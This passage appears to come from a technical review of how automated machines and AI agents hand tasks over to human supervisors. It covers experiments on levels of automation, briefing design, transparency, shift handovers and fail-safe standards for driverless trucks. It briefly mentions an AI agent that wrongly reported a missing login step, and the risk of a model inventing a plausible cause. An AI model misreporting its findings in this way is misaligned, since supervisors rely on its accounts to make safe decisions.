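If passivity is the problem, an obvious remedy is intermediate automation, which permanently divides each job between person and machine. In a 1997 paper, Kaber and Endsley report testing ten such divisions. They split the work into four functions: monitoring the situation, generating options, selecting one and carrying it out. The divisions ranged from fully manual control at level 1 to full automation at level 10, and at each level a person, a computer or both performed each function.

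Thirty university students used these levels to remove coloured boxes from a screen before the boxes reached the centre. There were always too many boxes to remove them all, so the students needed a strategy. Each student completed four 10-minute trials. In two trials, the automation failed three times, for one minute each time, and the student had to work manually. In each of the other two, the experimenters measured situation awareness with SAGAT at three random moments.

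Students regained control sooner, and dealt with more boxes during the failure, if they had been carrying out the actions themselves. This supports the view that the supervisor must be kept at work. But recovery was poor at a level called batch processing, where the students did most of the thinking by generating and selecting the options, and the computer only carried out the queue. Kaber and Endsley suggest that these students were concentrating on future boxes and so overlooked the current failure. A dispatcher who plans a morning's pallet moves and then lets the forklifts work through the list may be in the same position, because although he is busy, very little of his work concerns what the trucks are doing now.

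The results for awareness go against the view. Only comprehension differed reliably between levels of automation, and it was better at four of the more automated levels, including full automation, than under manual control. At these four levels, the computer chose the strategy, alone or with the student. Kaber and Endsley attribute the difference to a lighter workload, which left students more time to look around. At one of the four levels, automated decision making, students understood comparatively well which boxes mattered most but recovered badly when the automation failed, so this knowledge evidently did not make them ready to take over.

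Ten-minute trials with boxes cannot show skills fading over months, and people have little reason to rely on a system that fails three times in ten minutes. The experiment is therefore better evidence about passive processing than about complacency. An experiment with thirty students also cannot settle the wider dispute about whether recovery generally gets worse as the degree of automation rises.

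### Returning tasks on a schedule

A plant can also stay highly automated but return some of the work to operators from time to time. Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the process by hand for a short period each shift. If managers found that laughable, she wrote, they would have to provide simulator practice. Operators may welcome the chance to take control. She knew of one automated plant where operators switched the process to manual on the night shift unless managers were present.

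Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, tested such temporary returns in a flight simulation. Over three 30-minute sessions, participants steered and managed fuel by hand while watching for failures in an automated system that handled the engine readings. One group got the engine task back for 10 minutes in the middle of the second session. The experimenters called this "model-based" allocation because the time of the return was fixed in advance for everyone. In a "performance-based" group, whether a participant got the task back depended on how well he had monitored the automation.

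Both kinds of return improved monitoring of the automation. This is encouraging for industry, because a fixed timetable is much simpler to run than a system that assesses each person. However, people got better at noticing failures, which doesn't by itself show that they would understand a failure sooner or have a lower workload.

Ten minutes of manual work in every 90 also loses only a little output. Suppose a remote operator drives one forklift by hand for 10 minutes in every 90 and moves half as many pallets in that time as the software would. The truck loses 5 minutes' worth of output, or just under 6%. The manual period has to consist of real work, however. An operator who only ticks a box to confirm each pallet can do so without paying attention, as with Bainbridge's log. Bainbridge also advised against faking computer failures to keep operators alert, since they would stop trusting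 the computer.

Designers should distinguish between returning tasks to keep the supervisor involved and returning them to manage the supervisor's workload. Kaber and Endsley (2004), in *The effects of level of automation and adaptive automation on human performance*, describe intermediate automation as a way to keep operators involved, and adaptive automation, which shifts control between person and machine over time, as a way to manage workload. Giving the supervisor more tasks in quiet periods serves both aims. The aims conflict in busy periods, because a system that manages workload takes tasks away from the supervisor, who may lose track of the process just as it becomes difficult.

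*Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control* proposes keeping people within a band of "proper" workload, arguing that having too little to do can be as disastrous as having too much. It cites several studies, including the 1996 and 2004 experiments, as showing that adaptive automation improves performance and awareness, reduces workload and preserves skills. Not every study supports all of these claims. The 1996 experiment, for instance, is evidence about monitoring, and its three half-hour sessions are too short to show that anyone kept a skill they would otherwise have lost.

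### Brain signals and eye movements as triggers

Returning work to supervisors on a fixed schedule ignores whether they are paying attention, so some researchers want the timing to depend on the supervisor's state. Lagu's *Adaptive function allocation for human-machine systems* compared performance and heart rate as triggers. Performance is the more natural choice, but it can't be measured when the supervisor has nothing to do, and a missed event reveals a lapse in attention only after the lapse has happened.

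In *Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation*, Di Flumeri, De Crescenzio and colleagues (2019) measured the vigilance of 14 professional Italian air traffic controllers with electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity from the scalp. The controllers supervised simulated traffic at Munich airport in two 45-minute scenarios. In one, the automation stayed at its highest level and the controllers intervened only to prevent conflicts. In the other, software calculated a vigilance score from the EEG and could change the level of automation every 5 minutes. When the score was mostly low, the controllers had to give instructions to aircraft and resolve conflicts by hand. When it recovered, the automation took over again.

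Between the first and last 5 minutes, the vigilance score fell by 49.9% under constant high automation and by 21.4% with switching. The software classified 60% of the time as low vigilance under constant high automation, compared with 39% with switching. The controllers' average workload rating on a standard questionnaire was higher with switching, at 43 compared with 38. That difference was not statistically significant, but an experiment with only 14 people could easily have missed a real increase.

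The vigilance figures look better than they are, because the score that triggered the switches was also the main measure of success. The experimenters calibrated the score by having each controller watch automated traffic for 15 minutes. They assumed he was vigilant in the first 5 minutes, when they asked him two questions about the traffic, and no longer vigilant in the last 5. The low-automation mode also displayed questions about the traffic, so the score might rise whenever a controller is answering questions, whether or not he would spot a conflict sooner.

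Eye tracking provided a more independent check. Controllers first looked at newly arrived aircraft somewhat earlier in the scenario with switching, though the averages in both scenarios were only about 4 or 5 seconds. Di Flumeri and colleagues did not measure the controllers' performance, because the high automation left them so little to do, and they did not test a takeover after a failure. The low-automation mode also highlighted neglected aircraft and gave the controllers a larger sector, so the manual work may not account for all of the difference. The experiment had no condition with switches at random times, so it is unclear whether using EEG to time the switches worked any better than a simple timer would have.

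Ficarella, Maille and colleagues (2026) used eye movements to study the effect of waiting in *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance*. Twelve volunteers supervised a simplified autopilot for about 90 minutes and judged whether its changes of speed, altitude, heading and flap position followed a rule. The changes came 8 to 92 seconds apart. The experiment tests whether eye movements could serve as a trigger for returning work to the supervisor, but it did not reallocate any tasks, so it does not show whether returning work would help.

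Volunteers responded more slowly after longer waits, but about as accurately, with 90% of answers correct overall. The slowing was small, about a quarter of a second between the shortest and longest waits if the fitted response times are in seconds. The analysis excluded trials without a response, about 10% by the paper's count, although in a control room a missing response would matter more than a slow one. A supervisor who has waited four hours for a handoff may be in a much worse state than someone who has waited 92 seconds, but this experiment cannot show how much worse.

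After long waits, the volunteers' eyes moved less and rested longer on each spot. As the session went on, the volunteers blinked more often and for longer. This difference could affect the choice of remedy, since a bored supervisor may need work while a tired one may need a break. Dehais, Lafont and colleagues (2020), in *A Neuroergonomics Approach to Mental Workload, Engagement and Human Performance*, similarly distinguish engagement, the effort a person puts into the task, from arousal, their physical readiness to respond.

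Ficarella and colleagues show that eye movements before a change can predict whether the response will be fast or slow, but with at most 56% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. A warehouse that used this signal to decide when to return tasks to supervisors would pick the wrong moment almost as often as the right one.

### What switching costs

Critics can object that every return of a task is a handoff, with the same risks as any other. Operators need time to change from monitoring to controlling even when they choose the moment themselves, according to research that Bainbridge cites. They also have to know which tasks the computer is currently doing. If the tank supervisor wrongly believes that the AI controller has resumed control of the level, the practice session could cause an overflow.

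A trigger based on low attention makes this worse, because it gives control to the supervisor when he is least fit to have it. The handover should start while there is plenty of time to spare, for example with the tank half empty and the pump running slowly, and the supervisor should confirm that he has control. This is easier to arrange with a timetable than with a brain signal.

Giving the supervisor more work does not always help. Dehais and colleagues warn that very high demands also impair performance, and that people under stress may persist with a plan that no longer makes sense. In a study Bainbridge mentions, a computer aid made performance worse because the operator kept making the decisions himself and then had to check the computer's as well. Asking a supervisor to duplicate everything an AI agent does would probably have the same result.

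Keeping people at work also sacrifices some of the machine's performance. In the experiment with the coloured boxes, students let the most boxes reach the centre under fully manual control. With batch processing, the number of boxes they dealt with in normal operation was among the highest of any level, but their recovery after a failure was among the worst. A designer who considered only routine output would choose batch processing. How much output is worth sacrificing depends on how often the machine fails and how much harm a bad recovery does. For a forklift that stops safely with its forks down, a slightly quicker takeover may not justify even a 6% loss. Keeping people at work makes more sense for a chemical reactor that needs active control to stay stable, but mistakes during manual practice are also more dangerous there, which strengthens the case for a simulator.

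Bainbridge conceded that an operator's recent involvement does not help when a process fails within seconds and without warning signs, because even fresh knowledge of its state is useless then. Such a process needs a reliable automatic response. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she thought they should not build the process.

A supervisor also learns little about one machine by practicing on another. A remote operator who has just spent 10 minutes driving truck 4 has kept his feel for the controls. If truck 7 then stops at the far end of the building, he still has to find out what it was carrying and what its software has already tried.

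## The view that the supervisor must be told the right things

Truck 7's software already holds much of what the operator has to find out, including the load, the destination and the manoeuvres that failed. People who see a handoff mainly as a communication problem want the machine to pass on this information along with the controls. They believe a supervisor who has not operated a truck all day can still take it over safely, because a good briefing replaces the understanding he would have gained by doing the work himself.

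### What a briefing should contain

A list of facts is not enough for this purpose. Bishop, Stull and colleagues (2026), in *Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover*, give the example of a locked door. Someone taking over a job needs to know that the door is locked, but also that it blocks the way to the current goal and that he will soon need a particular key. The example runs through the three levels of situation awareness: perception, comprehension and projection. For a handoff from a machine, six items cover all three:

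| Item | What the supervisor learns | Main level |
|---|---|---|
| Current state | Where the machine is, what it is holding and what is still moving | Perception |
| Actions taken | What the machine has done or tried, and which steps nobody can undo | Perception |
| Goal | What the job is for and which limits apply | Comprehension |
| Reason for the handoff | What went wrong and what remains uncertain | Comprehension |
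| Time left | What will happen if nobody acts, and when | Projection |
| Options | What the supervisor can do and where each choice leads | Projection |

The goal is easy to leave out because it seems obvious to whoever set up the job, but a supervisor with eight machines may not remember what each was meant to achieve. Irreversible steps need a separate mention because they rule out some options. For example, if an AI agent has already promised a customer a delivery date, a supervisor who doesn't know this may plan around a different one. The time left should be the time until something happens in the process, such as a tank overflowing, not the time until the agent stops waiting for an answer.

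The draft protocol *CHAP* standardises several of these items. An agent that declines to decide must declare a category of reason, such as insufficient evidence, a conflict between policies or a limit on its authority. The category helps the supervisor choose whether to look for more evidence, settle which policy applies or find someone who may approve the action. The protocol's record for shift handoffs also lists the policy constraints in force, but it has no separate entry for irreversible steps, so a designer would have to add one. An agent's output can also cite the tool calls behind it, with a digital fingerprint of each input and output so that a reader can detect later changes to the record. The protocol does not protect against an agent that invents a citation, and its designers list empirical evaluation as future work.

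### Two briefings for the same stalled job

Suppose an AI agent is using a forklift to load 24 pallets onto a trailer that leaves at 15:00. At 14:35 the forklift stops because one pallet weighs far more than its label says. A weak briefing might read:

> Job 4471 has stopped because of a weight discrepancy. Loading went well until then, and the remaining pallets will follow once someone resolves it. Please review at your earliest convenience.

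All of this is true and pleasant to read. But the supervisor cannot tell which pallet is affected, or whether the discrepancy is 5 kg or 500 kg. The last sentence also suggests that there is no hurry. A better briefing would be:

> Forklift 7 has stopped in aisle B with pallet 20 on the floor. The label gives 480 kg, but the forklift's scale has shown 910 kg twice. Nobody has looked at the load, so the cause is unknown. The goal is to have 24 pallets on the trailer at dock 6 when it leaves at 15:00, and 19 are on board. The haulier already has papers for all 24, and only its office can change them. The options are to inspect pallet 20 first (start by 14:40), leave it behind and load the other four (start by 14:48), or ask the haulier to wait. If nobody answers, the forklift will stay where it is and the trailer will leave with 19 pallets.

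The two deadlines are based on 3 minutes to load a pallet and 5 minutes to inspect one. Loading four pallets takes 12 minutes, so the forklift has to start by 14:48. Inspecting pallet 20 and then loading all five takes 5 + 15 = 20 minutes, so the inspection has to start by 14:40. The supervisor therefore has 13 minutes for one option and only 5 for another, and a single figure for the time left would not show this difference.

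The supervisor also learns from the better briefing that nobody knows the cause. A language model could easily have given a plausible cause, such as a mislabelled pallet, and the supervisor might then have corrected the label and sent an overweight load to the trailer.

### Experiments on transparent automation

Most of the experimental evidence for this view comes from research on agent transparency, which means displaying what an automated system is doing, why, and what it will do next. In *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022) reviewed 17 experiments that compared more and less transparent systems. Only five, the closest to a handoff, had participants supervise the automation and intervene when necessary. In six others, participants judged the automation's proposals, and in the remaining six they only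 watched.

Nine of the 17 studies measured situation awareness, and they found either an improvement or no effect. The extra information increased workload in only two studies. One of these measured workload by how long people's eyes rested on the display. In the other, workload probably rose because participants had more text to read. Several studies found a lower workload, presumably because people no longer had to work out what the machine was doing.

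Results for response time are less consistent. Among the studies in which people judged proposals, two found faster responses with more transparency, one found slower responses and one found no difference. The accuracy results support transparency more strongly. In three studies, people who saw more of the reasoning were better at accepting correct proposals and rejecting incorrect ones, and no study found that their decisions got worse.

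Some of the information in these experiments resembled a handoff briefing. In one study of drone operators, a drone could display the message "Please control my altitude and speed, I can follow my flight path", which made clear what the operator had to take over and what the drone would keep doing. Participants reported better awareness when they could communicate with the drone in this way. But adding the purpose of each manoeuvre to a ground robot's messages made no difference to awareness in another experiment. If a robot reports an obstacle on the left and a turn to the right, most people can guess that it is avoiding a collision.

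The most relevant results for industry come from three experiments by Skraaning and Jamieson with licensed nuclear operators. In the first two, the control-room displays showed the automation's activity next to the equipment concerned, and additional displays gave details. Operators responded faster to disturbances, noticed more deviations in the process and found the work less demanding. In the second experiment, they also rated their awareness higher when spoken feedback explained why equipment had failed as well as what had failed. However, these were self-ratings (SART), so the operators may only have felt better informed.

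In the third experiment, an agent ran the start-up of the whole plant, and separate displays showed its current step, alerts, and past and ongoing activities. These displays, however, did not improve operators' awareness or workload, and operators who had them detected fewer process deviations and checked less information. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that operators could not monitor both the agent and the process, and that the separate displays drew their attention away from the plant.

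This result suggests putting a briefing where the supervisor already has to look, for example by marking pallet 20 in the forklift's camera view. However, the location of the displays may not have been the cause, because the third experiment also used a much more independent kind of automation. The wider evidence is also limited. Twelve of the 17 studies used participants without expertise in the task, about half were set in the military, and some had as few as 10 participants. The search for studies ended in January 2021, before language-model agents that write their own explanations came into use.

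### What one shift tells the next

Process plants have long faced a similar problem, because each crew hands a running process to the next. The incoming operators know how to run it but have missed the last several hours. In a review of research on such handovers, Bishop and colleagues cite an official investigation of a toxic release at DuPont's La Porte chemical plant as a case where poor communication at handover contributed to the failure.

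Bosua and Venkitachalam found in case studies of workplaces, including factories and customer service, that the most common aid is a handover sheet, a standard form for whatever the next shift needs to know. Workplaces without such a form lost time to repeated work, and one chief executive complained that employees kept solving the same problems. An AI agent's briefing should likewise include its failed attempts, or the supervisor may spend his first few minutes repeating them.

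Handover formats differ in how much interpretation they include. Hospitals use SBAR (situation, background, assessment, recommendation), which gives an overall account of the patient and what to do next. Air traffic controllers use a checklist called PRAWNS for separate facts, such as the runway in use and the air pressure, and rely on the incoming controller to know what they imply. The checklist is quicker and probably suits an operator who runs the same unit every day. A supervisor who covers many machines will more often need an interpretation, but then depends on it being right.

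Hospitals provide the best evidence that the structure of a handover affects results. After they introduced I-PASS, a standard format for spoken and written handovers, medical errors and preventable harm to patients fell significantly. These handovers were between clinicians who could question each other, so structuring a message from an automated forklift may not produce as large a benefit.

Plants could also choose more systematically what to include in a briefing. Rosario and colleagues used Bayesian belief networks, which model how variables depend on each other, to estimate which process variables most affect the incoming worker's awareness. The outgoing worker can then mention these first. Someone has to list the variables by hand, which is feasible for a tank but harder for an AI agent whose tasks change from day to day.

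Software is clearly better than people at looking things up. Junior doctors in one study were more likely to rely on memory for information that took longer to verify, and made more mistakes as a result. A controller can read every valve position in an instant. Plants already use digital shift logs that automatically record data from the control system, although according to Bishop and colleagues the claims for these tools come largely from industry material rather than peer-reviewed studies. These logs miss anything without a sensor, such as a strange noise from a pump or an outgoing operator's suspicion that a valve is sticking.

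### Combining machine records with human notes

Bishop and colleagues tested whether software can combine the two kinds of information. Thirteen students played a computer game in which they fetched medicines and carried messages for five patients in different rooms. They had 10 minutes, interrupted halfway by a memory game, and could not finish, so every patient still needed something at the end. The students then had 5 minutes to write a report for a successor who did not know the game.

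The game logged where each student went and what he picked up or delivered. It did not record conversations, so only the student knew what a patient had asked for. This gave 13 pairs of records, each with an accurate but incomplete log and a human report that covered more but contained mistakes.

The software first converted both records into simple statements, for example that a certain patient is in room 2. It then marked each statement as confirmed by both records, found in only one, or conflicting. Next it removed outdated statements, such as a need for medicine that the patient had since received. Finally, OpenAI's small language model GPT-4.1-mini wrote a report from the remaining statements. For comparison, the same model wrote summaries directly from the raw log and the student's report.

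The experimenters scored each report by how much searching it would save a successor. If a report narrowed the search from five rooms to two, for example, it earned 1 − 2/5 = 60% of the cost of searching all five. A false statement incurred a cost equal to that of finding out the truth without help. For an overall figure, they counted misinformation three times, because someone who acts on a false statement goes to the wrong place and then still has to search:

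overall cost = (maximum search cost − search cost saved) + 3 × misinformation cost

The reconciled reports saved far more searching than the students' own reports (a median of 549 units compared with 159) and more than reports based on the log alone. Direct summaries saved about as much as the reconciled reports but contained much more misinformation. They repeated the students' mistakes and added statements that were in neither source.

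| Report | Median misinformation cost | Median overall cost |
|---|---|---|
| Student's own report | 136 | 1,151 |
| Direct summary of both records | 180 | 773 |
| Reconciled report | 46 | 370 |
| Report from the log alone | 0 | 275 |

The last row does not fit the idea that more information is better. By the overall measure, a report from the log alone did better than one that also drew on the student's account, because the software could not check what only the student had seen. The experimenters chose the factor of three themselves and based no conclusions on this measure. With a lower factor, the reconciled reports would look better. In a plant, the right factor depends on what a false statement could lead someone to do, which could range from searching the wrong aisle for a few minutes to opening the wrong valve and causing an accident.

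Reconciliation also lost its advantage over direct summaries when a stronger model was used. When GPT-5.6-terra summarized both records directly, its reports saved more searching than any others, with no increase in misinformation. Its median overall cost was 203, compared with 233 when the same model used the reconciliation software. A company with access to a strong model may therefore not need the extra software to get an accurate report. Reconciliation still lets people trace each statement to its source, which matters in accident investigations. But the finished reports did not show these sources, so a successor could not have used them to decide what to check.

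Nobody used any of these reports to take over the game, which is the largest gap in the evidence. The scores estimate how much searching a report could save someone who reads, believes and remembers it. They do not show that this person would resume the task sooner or make fewer mistakes.

The log in the game was also always correct, but a handoff from an AI agent may not be. The agent in the Microsoft code library reported that a login step was missing when it was there. Its record of the commands it ran could be accurate while its account of what it found was wrong. Software that writes a briefing should therefore treat an agent's conclusions as claims to check, much as Bishop and colleagues treated the students' reports.

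On average, about a third of the clauses in the students' reports gave advice, such as to concentrate on one patient at a time, instead of facts about the current state. The software left out this advice, and the scoring gave no credit for it. Bishop and colleagues propose a two-part report, with the verified state first, then a labelled section for the person's advice and unverified observations. A warehouse could do the same with notes from floor staff, who may know, for example, that a certain supplier's pallets often arrive with the wrong labels.

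### Returning to a task, and showing what happened

A supervisor usually has to break off another task to read a briefing. *Cognitive effects of prolonged continuous human-machine interaction* (Hinss, Brock and Roy, 2022) reviews laboratory experiments on task switching. People are slower and less accurate just after a switch, and in most of the experiments this effect grew as they became tired over one to three hours. Fatigue did more harm when participants had to remember which task came next than when they had a cue. This is a reason to state the next decision in the briefing even if the supervisor ought to know it.

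In one experiment, participants given more time to prepare for a switch reacted faster afterwards, but their preparation and reaction together took longer. A study that starts timing at the switch would therefore overstate the benefit of early warnings. Early warnings still make sense if the supervisor can prepare while the machine is working normally.

Hinss and colleagues describe an experiment in which mentally tired people explored a complex computer interface less systematically. A tired supervisor may never open the third tab of a dashboard, so a briefing should not put information about irreversible steps there.

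Another way to help a supervisor catch up is to show them a replay of what happened. *Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Andersson and Othman, 2026), a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, studied simulated goods transport by an unmanned ground vehicle with a drone flying ahead of it. Thirty-three participants watched videos from both. In half the runs, the ground vehicle sometimes stopped and asked whether they wanted to take over. They only had to choose, because the simulator did not yet allow manual driving.

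In three of the four videos, a recap of the drone's earlier footage appeared 4 to 7 seconds before the request. This was a production error rather than part of the experimental design, so the thesis cannot show whether the recap improved decisions. Eye tracking shows that it attracted attention, as the time participants spent looking at the drone's view rose sharply shortly before the request. One participant singled out the recap as very helpful.

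The experiment is more informative about the danger of old information. In half of the situations, the drone's footage showed an obstacle that was no longer there when the ground vehicle arrived. Participants chose to take over in 31.8% of these cases, compared with 7.6% when the two views agreed. Several participants were unsure what time the recap showed.

Andersson and Othman still recommend a recap before a takeover decision, with safeguards. The screen should show how far the drone's footage is ahead of or behind the vehicle, and a marker on the map should show where the drone recorded it. The operator should also be able to rewind and fast-forward the footage and return to the live view with one button. Replays of stationary equipment also need a time stamp. A replay of a forklift's last 20 seconds might show the wrap catching on a fork, but the supervisor has to know that someone may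 have cleared it since.

### Slow reading, false summaries and persuasive advice

Briefings can use up the time they are supposed to save. The better briefing about pallet 20 has a little over 100 words and takes about half a minute to read at 200 words a minute, which is a small part of the tank supervisor's 16 minutes. But the driver of an automated lorry could read only about 33 words in 10 seconds, and would have to take his eyes off the road to do it. He needs something like a spoken "steer left", with any explanation given before the handoff or after the danger has passed.

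A short briefing can work about as well as a full one. Bishop and colleagues compared full reports with shorter ones that covered only outstanding needs and where to meet them. Both saved about the same amount of searching, so the short reports saved much more per word. The short reports left out completed actions, which was harmless in a game where a delivered message needs no further attention. In a plant, a completed action may be irreversible, so the supervisor may still need to know about it.

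Critics also point out that a fluent summary can be false, and that good writing makes this harder to notice. Showing where each statement comes from might help, but longer explanations would not. In the case of the tank with the stuck sensor, if the briefing describes the level as normal, the supervisor has no reason to doubt it. If it reads "60%, one sensor, no change for 40 minutes, pump running", he can see that something is wrong, because the level should rise as the tank fills.

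A related problem with recommendations is that once the supervisor has read that he should leave pallet 20 behind, he may look for reasons to agree and stop considering the alternatives. The transparency experiments are mildly reassuring, because explanations helped people reject bad proposals. However, van de Merwe and colleagues also report a study in which airline pilots checked proposed diversions less when the system was more transparent. The number of checks alone cannot show whether the pilots saved themselves unnecessary work or trusted a good explanation too easily.

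A designer could put the evidence before the recommendation and name one observation that would show the recommendation is wrong. For a pallet, this might be a second load hidden under the wrap. This takes time, so it suits a stopped forklift better than a moving lorry, where a single clear instruction is probably safer than a balanced set of options.

A briefing also depends on the system that has just failed. A silent failure produces no briefing, and if a forklift misreads a label and later stops for another reason, its briefing will repeat the mistake. To prepare for a crash, a plant can have a separate computer save the controller's state every few seconds, with the time of the last update. Even then, the supervisor learns only what was true before the crash, and a pump may still be filling a tank while he reads.

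## The view that the machine must be safe without the supervisor

Supporters of automatic fallback argue that a person should never be the only safeguard against harm from a fault. They want every machine to reach a safe state by itself before the supervisor takes over and decides how work resumes. If a switch has already stopped a pump, for example, the supervisor can take his time over the briefing.

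Part of the case for this view is arithmetic. On the usual assumption that an operator fails one time in ten, a tank whose controller hands over five times a year overflows about every two years. If the plant adds a high-level switch that closes the inlet valve and fails one time in 100, and the two failures are independent, the tank overflows 5 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.005 times a year, or once in 200 years. Even if the operator comes to trust the switch so much that he ignores the alarm altogether, the tank overflows only about every 20 years.

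The switch also makes the handoff less urgent. Suppose it trips when the tank is 5 minutes from overflowing. The valve takes 3 minutes to close, so the tank won't overflow even if the supervisor takes his 16 minutes. He can spend an hour finding the faulty sensor. He still has a deadline, because whatever the tank supplies will eventually run dry, but missing it means lost production rather than a spill.

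### What an automatic fallback needs

First, something has to detect that the machine must stop. The tank's switch reacts to a high level, whatever the cause, so it doesn't have to detect that the AI controller has failed. This is more dependable than having the controller monitor itself, since a controller that estimates the level wrongly will also be wrong about whether to stop.

The equipment that stops the machine has to keep working when the controller fails. A switch that reads the same stuck sensor as the controller does not help, and neither does a valve that only the controller can close. Separate equipment can also fail, as the switch at Buncefield did, so staff have to test it regularly.

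Finally, the machine must be able to wait without creating a new danger. If the switch closes the valve but the pump keeps running, the pump may overheat, so the switch must also stop the pump. This requirement applies to every machine and is easiest to meet for one that can stand still.

### Driverless trucks

Warehouses adopted this principle long before they had AI. *Safety of industrial trucks*, the Belgian standards body NBN's entry for the 1997 European standard EN 1525, defines a driverless truck as one in which "the safety of operation does not depend on an operator". The international standard ISO 3691-4 replaced EN 1525 in 2020 and tightened the stopping requirement.

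Under the old standard, a truck's person detector only had to generate a signal that let the brakes stop the truck. TÜV Rheinland's *ISO 3691-4:2020 A Standard for Automated Guided Vehicles* (2021) explains that the truck must now stop before its rigid parts or its load touch a stationary person. Assessors therefore have to examine the detector and the brakes together. Both the detection system and the brake control must reach performance level d, the second highest of five reliability grades, which corresponds to less than one dangerous failure per million hours.

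How far ahead the truck has to detect a person depends on its speed:

stopping distance = speed × reaction time + speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration)

A truck moving at 1.5 metres per second, with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and a deceleration of 1 metre per second squared (all invented figures), travels 0.45 metres before braking and 1.125 metres while braking, so it needs about 1.6 metres to stop. If a wet floor halves the deceleration, it needs 2.7 metres. A detection range of 2 metres would be adequate on the dry floor but not on the wet one.

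The standard allows a truck to change its detection field automatically with its speed, direction and load. *A Digital Twin Approach for Adaptive Compliance in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2023) quotes this clause and calls such requirements ambiguous and general, because designers can interpret them in different ways. It also treats slowing down as an extra layer of safety that doesn't interrupt the delivery. With the figures above, a truck that has slowed to 0.3 metres per second needs only about 14 centimetres to stop. In one case that TÜV Rheinland reproduces from the standard, that speed is the maximum for a truck with its person detection muted, in a hazard zone with floor markings or extra warnings.

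These rules protect someone standing still. If a worker steps out from behind a rack one metre ahead, the truck in the example will hit him even if everything works. According to TÜV Rheinland, the standard does not cover people who step into a truck's path. Performance level d also measures how rarely the equipment fails, not how much the detector can pick up. Blaise (2026), of the French workplace safety institute INRS, adds that the machine, its load or an obstacle it has struck may fall on someone. INRS is studying how to use such machines within the limits of current person detection.

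### Vehicles that need no ready driver

A car under UN Regulation 157 normally gives its driver time to respond before it stops itself. In the widely used classification by the engineering association SAE International, this is level 3 automation, which relies on a person being ready to take over. A level 4 vehicle must be able to reach a "minimal risk condition" without human help. It may ask a remote supervisor how to get past a closed road, but it must still be able to reach that condition if the supervisor never answers.

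The difference determines what a haulier's remote supervisor has to be ready for. If a level 3 lorry fails, the supervisor or a driver in the cab has seconds to regain control, whereas a level 4 lorry that fails will already have stopped when the supervisor deals with it. The classification defines what a level 4 system must do, but doesn't establish that a given lorry can do it. Evidence that the fallback works has to cover the faults that could disable it, such as a loss of braking pressure or power.

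### The supervisory function in European law

*Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, extends this approach to autonomous mobile machinery in general. In the version consolidated in May 2026, it applies from 20 January 2027, when it replaces a 2006 directive. It covers machinery mounted on lorries but not the lorries themselves, and it excludes seagoing ships and the machinery on board them.

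Manufacturers must first design hazards out, then add protective measures, and only then inform users about any remaining risk. An autonomous machine must work inside an enclosed zone, detect people and obstacles, or do both if the risk assessment calls for it. Its control system must perform the safety functions by itself, even while carrying out a supervisor's remote orders. A steering failure must not affect the machine's safety.

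Where relevant, the machine also needs a supervisory function, which the regulation defines as remote, non-permanent surveillance through a device that receives information or alerts and gives limited orders. The supervisor can use it to do only three things:

- stop the machine
- start it
- move it to a safe position and a safe state

The machine may accept these orders only when the supervisor can see its movement and working area, directly or indirectly, and its protective devices are operational. The supervisory function must give the supervisor "a complete and accurate view" of what the machine is doing and alert them to present or impending dangers that require intervention. The machine must not be able to operate unless this function is active.

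The limit on orders affects the forklift with the torn wrap because its remote operator steers the forks into the pallet, which goes beyond stopping, starting or moving the truck to safety. The regulation defines a person who guides a machine by remote control as a driver. Its separate rules for remote-controlled machines require them to stop automatically if the driver loses control, a safety-related part develops a fault, or no validation signal arrives within a specified time. A truck that passes from supervision to remote driving therefore needs a fallback in both modes.

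Read literally, the conditions apply to the remote stop as well as the remote start, so a supervisor whose camera had failed could not stop the truck. This is almost certainly not intended. The machine's own safety functions should cover this case, but it would be wise to design the system to accept the stop command whatever the camera shows.

The European Union also requires manufacturers to avoid monitoring tasks that demand lengthy concentration. This fits the evidence that people are bad at watching uneventful screens, and a machine that stops by itself makes it possible to avoid such tasks. But the supervisor must still intervene in some dangers, including unforeseen ones, and the section on the supervisory function specifies no response time. It covers what supervisors can see and which orders they can give, but not whether they have understood the situation.

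Truck makers cannot rely on ISO 3691-4 to fill these gaps. DIN's *Industrial trucks* (2026) lists a draft revision open for public comment until 9 September 2026. The scope published in BSI's *Industrial trucks. Safety requirements and verification* excludes hazards related to the supervisory function and to self-evolving behaviour such as artificial intelligence. Unless the final version differs, manufacturers will have to show compliance on both points by other means.

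### Giving control to the system with the better picture

Sometimes a machine can avoid stopping because another system has more information. Markaj, Jobs and Gehlhoff (2026), in *World-Model-Aware Responsibility Allocation in Heterogeneous Logistics Systems*, propose a way to decide which system should be in charge at any moment. In a port or warehouse, a central system usually directs the vehicles and keeps a world model, a picture of where everything is, while each vehicle builds its own from its sensors. If the two models differ, the central system and the vehicle may each act on their own model and block each other.

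The framework covers how recent and consistent the central picture is, and how well the central system can observe the equipment the vehicle is approaching. Highly automated equipment usually reports its state in detail, while a manual station may report very little.

| Central picture | Equipment ahead | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Good | Well observed | The central system |
| Good | Poorly observed | The vehicle, for the final approach |
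| Poor | Well observed | The vehicle, which must also flag the problem |
| Poor | Poorly observed | Neither: the vehicle halts, escalates and waits for clearance |

Control passes to the vehicle when it comes within a set distance, when its sensors contradict the central system's picture, or when the last update is too old. Control returns to the central system when the vehicle finishes or detects a deadlock. The receiving system has to acknowledge each transfer, or there may be a gap in which neither system is in charge. A handoff to a person can leave the same gap if the machine gives up control before the person confirms that they have it.

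Markaj and colleagues tested the idea in a simulation. The central system sent two vehicles to the same transfer point, which its outdated information listed as ready although the point was still moving. Under fixed central control, both vehicles committed to the transfer, the second after 12 seconds, and neither could complete it. Under the new framework, the first vehicle took charge after 7 seconds because it had come close enough. Its sensors showed the point's true state, the central system updated its information and held the second vehicle back, and both transfers went through. The result was the same when they sent the messages through VDA 5050, a standard interface for automated vehicles.

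In this test, the framework rated the central picture as good, although the picture was wrong about the one fact that mattered. The vehicle caught the error because it takes control near poorly observed equipment regardless of the rating. A rule that halts the vehicle when both pictures are rated poor would not have helped, nor will it help when both systems are wrong with high confidence.

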